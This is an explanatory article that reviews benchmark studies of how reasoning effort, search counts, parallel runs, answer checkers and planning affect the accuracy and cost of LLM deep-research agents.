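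Adding search results halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Seal-Hard. R1 couldn't choose its own searches in this test. Software put Google results into its prompt, as it did for o3-mini, while the other models in the table used ChatGPT's built-in search. R1's accuracy fell most on questions whose answers never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%, apparently because the results led it to abandon correct answers it already knew.

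Pham and colleagues also varied the effort setting on Seal-0. The number of correct answers is in brackets, calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% (2) | 2.7% (3) | 1.8% (2) |
| o4-mini | 6.3% (7) | 5.4% (6) | 4.5% (5) |
| o3 | 11.7% (13) | 17.1% (19) | 14.4% (16) |

Pham and colleagues conclude that more effort gives no reliable gain and that performance often levels off or declines early. These three models clearly show no reliable gain, but the declines amount to one to three questions and could easily be chance. GPT-5 scored best at high effort, although they describe its overall trend as similar.

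One proposed explanation is that a longer chain of thought may amplify misleading information. Some answers fit this explanation. When asked how many times a US team had won a university programming contest after 1997, o3 recalled a win by MIT and tentatively reached the correct answer, one, but then answered zero. But nobody tested whether the extra length caused such errors. For o3-mini, the search results were already in the prompt, so higher effort allowed more reasoning about the same evidence but no search for better evidence.

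Repeated attempts produced more correct answers than longer reasoning did, though a user would still have to work out which answer to trust. With five attempts per question at medium effort, o3-mini answered 9% of Seal-0 questions correctly at least once and o4-mini answered 16.2%, roughly three times their single-attempt scores.

People found the questions hard too. Five researchers with Google and a limit of 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on 50 questions from Seal-Hard, where o3 scored 28.0%. They gave about 53% of their answers within five minutes, and 53% of those were right. The rest must have been right only about 23% of the time:

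(0.388 − 0.528 × 0.530) ÷ 0.472 ≈ 0.23

The researchers needed more time on the harder questions, so taking longer probably didn't make them worse. If an agent's longer runs are more often wrong, harder questions may be the reason there too.

### More thought on less misleading questions

FutureSearch found that higher effort settings raised some models' scores and lowered others' on Deep Research Bench, whose questions weren't chosen to mislead. The scores and costs are in FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* and its February 2026 follow-up.

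| Model | Score, low effort | Score, high effort | Cost per task, low | Cost per task, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | $0.27 | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 | $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 | $0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 | $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 | $0.14 |

High effort cost more for every model, but most of the differences in score are too small to trust. With about 150 tasks, a single score can have a standard error of up to 4 points, although using the same tasks at both settings reduces the noise in the comparison. The earlier post says GPT-5 lost 3 points, but the post's table shows a loss of 1.5 points.

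FutureSearch suggests that, because the hard part of web research is finding information, models use extra reasoning to second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources. This is plausible, but the posts give no evidence from traces. It also can't be true of every model, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro later did better with higher effort.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured the cost of extra effort on 1,188 shorter questions, half of them unanswerable. They used this formula:

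tokens per correct response = total of (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ number of correct responses

Abstaining counts as correct when a question has no answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Raising o4-mini from low to high effort increased its accuracy on answerable questions from 74.1% to 74.6% and lowered correct abstentions from 46.6% to 45.4%. That is about three more correct answers and seven fewer correct abstentions, while token use per correct response rose from 517 to 1,492. A deep research version of o4-mini used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, which makes it a poor choice for questions like the one about tigers.

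### Searching after the evidence has arrived

Xie and colleagues also varied the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. o4-mini's accuracy on answerable questions improved greatly with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off. Its ability to abstain got steadily worse as the limit rose.

On harder questions, most searches also find no new relevant document. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior*, the share was between 77.5% and 93.6%, depending on the agent. The share of wasted searches is lower, because a search that rules out a wrong candidate is useful even if it finds no relevant document. The most accurate of the six agents, GLM 5.1, ran a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, ran a median of 33.

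Incorrect runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, but the paper doesn't conclude that searching caused the errors. Many agents kept searching because they hadn't found the evidence, and 48% to 64% of the incorrect runs never retrieved a document with enough information to answer the question. Stopping those runs sooner would save money but wouldn't produce a right answer.

Training may encourage unnecessary searches. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an extra search carries no penalty and might help. *SAAS* (2026) trained an agent this way and measured how often it kept searching when it no longer needed to. The rate rose to about 50% during training. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that identified the right answer at step 7 and then ran more than 10 further searches. Another agent, GLM 4.5 Air, kept checking until it had used all 200 of its steps, and never gave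 an answer.

### Where more searching helped

The best evidence for longer runs comes from forcing an agent to continue. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested open models on 100 BrowseComp questions in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*. Raising the search limit did little, because the agents often stopped well short of it. When the scaffold prompted GLM-4.5 to keep searching after its first answer, its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%. Repeating the prompt over several rounds raised Qwen3's accuracy from 8% to 18%. Further rounds eventually made performance worse.

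Other tests also favour more effort:

- In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, higher effort improved gpt-oss-20b's accuracy and the share of relevant documents it found. At high effort it was also less overconfident.
- *SciExplore* (2026) found that systems that searched more did better on scientific questions. Deep research agents did best, while GPT-5.1 with search averaged fewer than two searches and did poorly. These systems differ in many other ways, though.
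- In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 only skimmed the literature in two trial runs without reasoning. It did a better review with extra-high reasoning, although the resulting papers were still weak.

These results are consistent with the finding that wrong runs tend to be long. A higher limit lets an agent finish questions it would otherwise abandon, while the questions that use up the whole limit are mostly the hard ones. *DeepDive* (2025) found both patterns in one agent. The agent's accuracy rose steadily as the limit on tool calls increased, but when it ran several times on the same question, the answer reached with the fewest calls was more reliable than the most common answer.

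### Parallel runs and parallel searches

Running an agent several times gives it new chances to start in the right direction. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, GLM-4.5 answered 16% of the questions correctly with one run per question. With 32 runs, it got the right answer at least once on 67% of them. Choosing the right answer from among the runs was much harder. Another model, K2, found the right answer at least once in 16 runs on about 34% of questions, but its most common answer was right on only about 12%.

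Zeng and colleagues therefore had a second agent check each candidate answer. GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find an answer and only 18 to check one. With eight runs and a majority vote, accuracy was 35.7%. Adding the checker raised it to 45% with about 100 more calls, while adding 24 runs instead raised it to only 40.8% with about 560 more calls. But BrowseComp's questions are designed to have answers that are easy to check. A checker would find it much harder to judge which of eight long reports had left out the least.

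An agent can also make several searches at once within a single run. In *W&D* (2026), an agent limited to one tool call per turn reached 66% on 100 BrowseComp tasks for $102.50. With three calls per turn, it reached 68% for $65.70 and took about 40% less time. This works best when the searches don't depend on each other. For example, once the chess agent knows there are monthly posts, it can look for several of them at the same time.

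Better search results can help an agent more than extra reasoning. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) had a model reorder the results by relevance before the agent used them. Moderate reordering often improved accuracy more than extra reasoning during the search did, and it cost less.

### Does a detailed plan help?

A plan helps if it keeps the agent on the question and can change with the evidence. *DeepPlanner* (2025) removed the planning stage from an agent and retrained it under the same conditions. In the example it presents, the agent without a plan became short-sighted and gave a wrong answer. However, o1-preview did worst in the scaffold that made it keep an explicit plan, and the OPPO team listed rigid planning among its 14 types of failure. The team argues that resilience matters more than the intensity of an agent's reasoning, which fits the excess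 deaths case.

A plan's strategy also matters more than its level of detail. Bosse and colleagues watched o3 compile a list of facilities by running a general search and checking each facility in the results. They thought a better plan would have been to list the companies likely to own such facilities and search for each company. That plan is no longer than o3's, but it could find facilities that the general search had missed.

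### When extra effort pays

Extra effort helps most when there is a known gap and a new way to fill it. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts at the lowest effort and raises it only after a check shows the answer is wrong. For every model and benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest setting, and it was cheaper for most of the proprietary models. The comparison favored the policy, because each failed check gave the model another attempt. The policy also depended on reliable checks, which web research rarely has.

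Effort can also vary within a run. *Ares* (2026) trained a model to choose the effort level for each step. On BrowseComp-Plus, its agent scored 41.3%, nearly matching high effort throughout while using 41.8% fewer reasoning tokens. The paper found deep research very sensitive to effort, so low effort throughout would have hurt performance too much to justify the reduction in tokens.

An agent can decide when to stop by writing down, before it starts, what would count as enough. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) proposes this for each step of a research task. For the chess question, enough could be a figure for both titles in each of the twelve months, with a link to the post. If September is missing, searching again is worthwhile as long as the agent tries something different, such as browsing the site's news archive. If several approaches find nothing, the agent should report the gap. Once it has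 all twelve figures, it should check them against the posts and finish.
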